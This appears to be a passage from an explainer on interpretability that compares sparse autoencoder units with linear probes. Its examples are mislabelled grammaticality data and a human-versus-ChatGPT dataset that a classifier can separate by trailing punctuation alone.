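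Chance correlations are a bigger problem here than when matching ten units to known factors. With 16,384 independent, roughly normal units and 100 texts, the strongest chance correlation would typically be about 0.4, so a unit found this way needs testing on new texts. By then the concept has a name, and a labelled probe can be used for the test.

CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the output of a unit that responded to ungrammatical text conflicted with many of these labels, and that the unit was often right. For 1,000 of the sentences, they also took a majority vote of three language models, which differed from the original label 25% of the time. On sentences with wrong labels, the unit was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe, probably because the probe had learned some of the labelling errors.

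The other dataset contained text by people and by ChatGPT. One unit distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style.

Kantamneni and colleagues later also used ordinary probes to find both problems. To find the one involving full stops, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checked where it responded most strongly. The sparse autoencoder was more convenient because public descriptions of many of its units already exist. It can also split a classifier's evidence into several units that can be inspected separately, whereas a probe combines everything that predicts the label into one direction.
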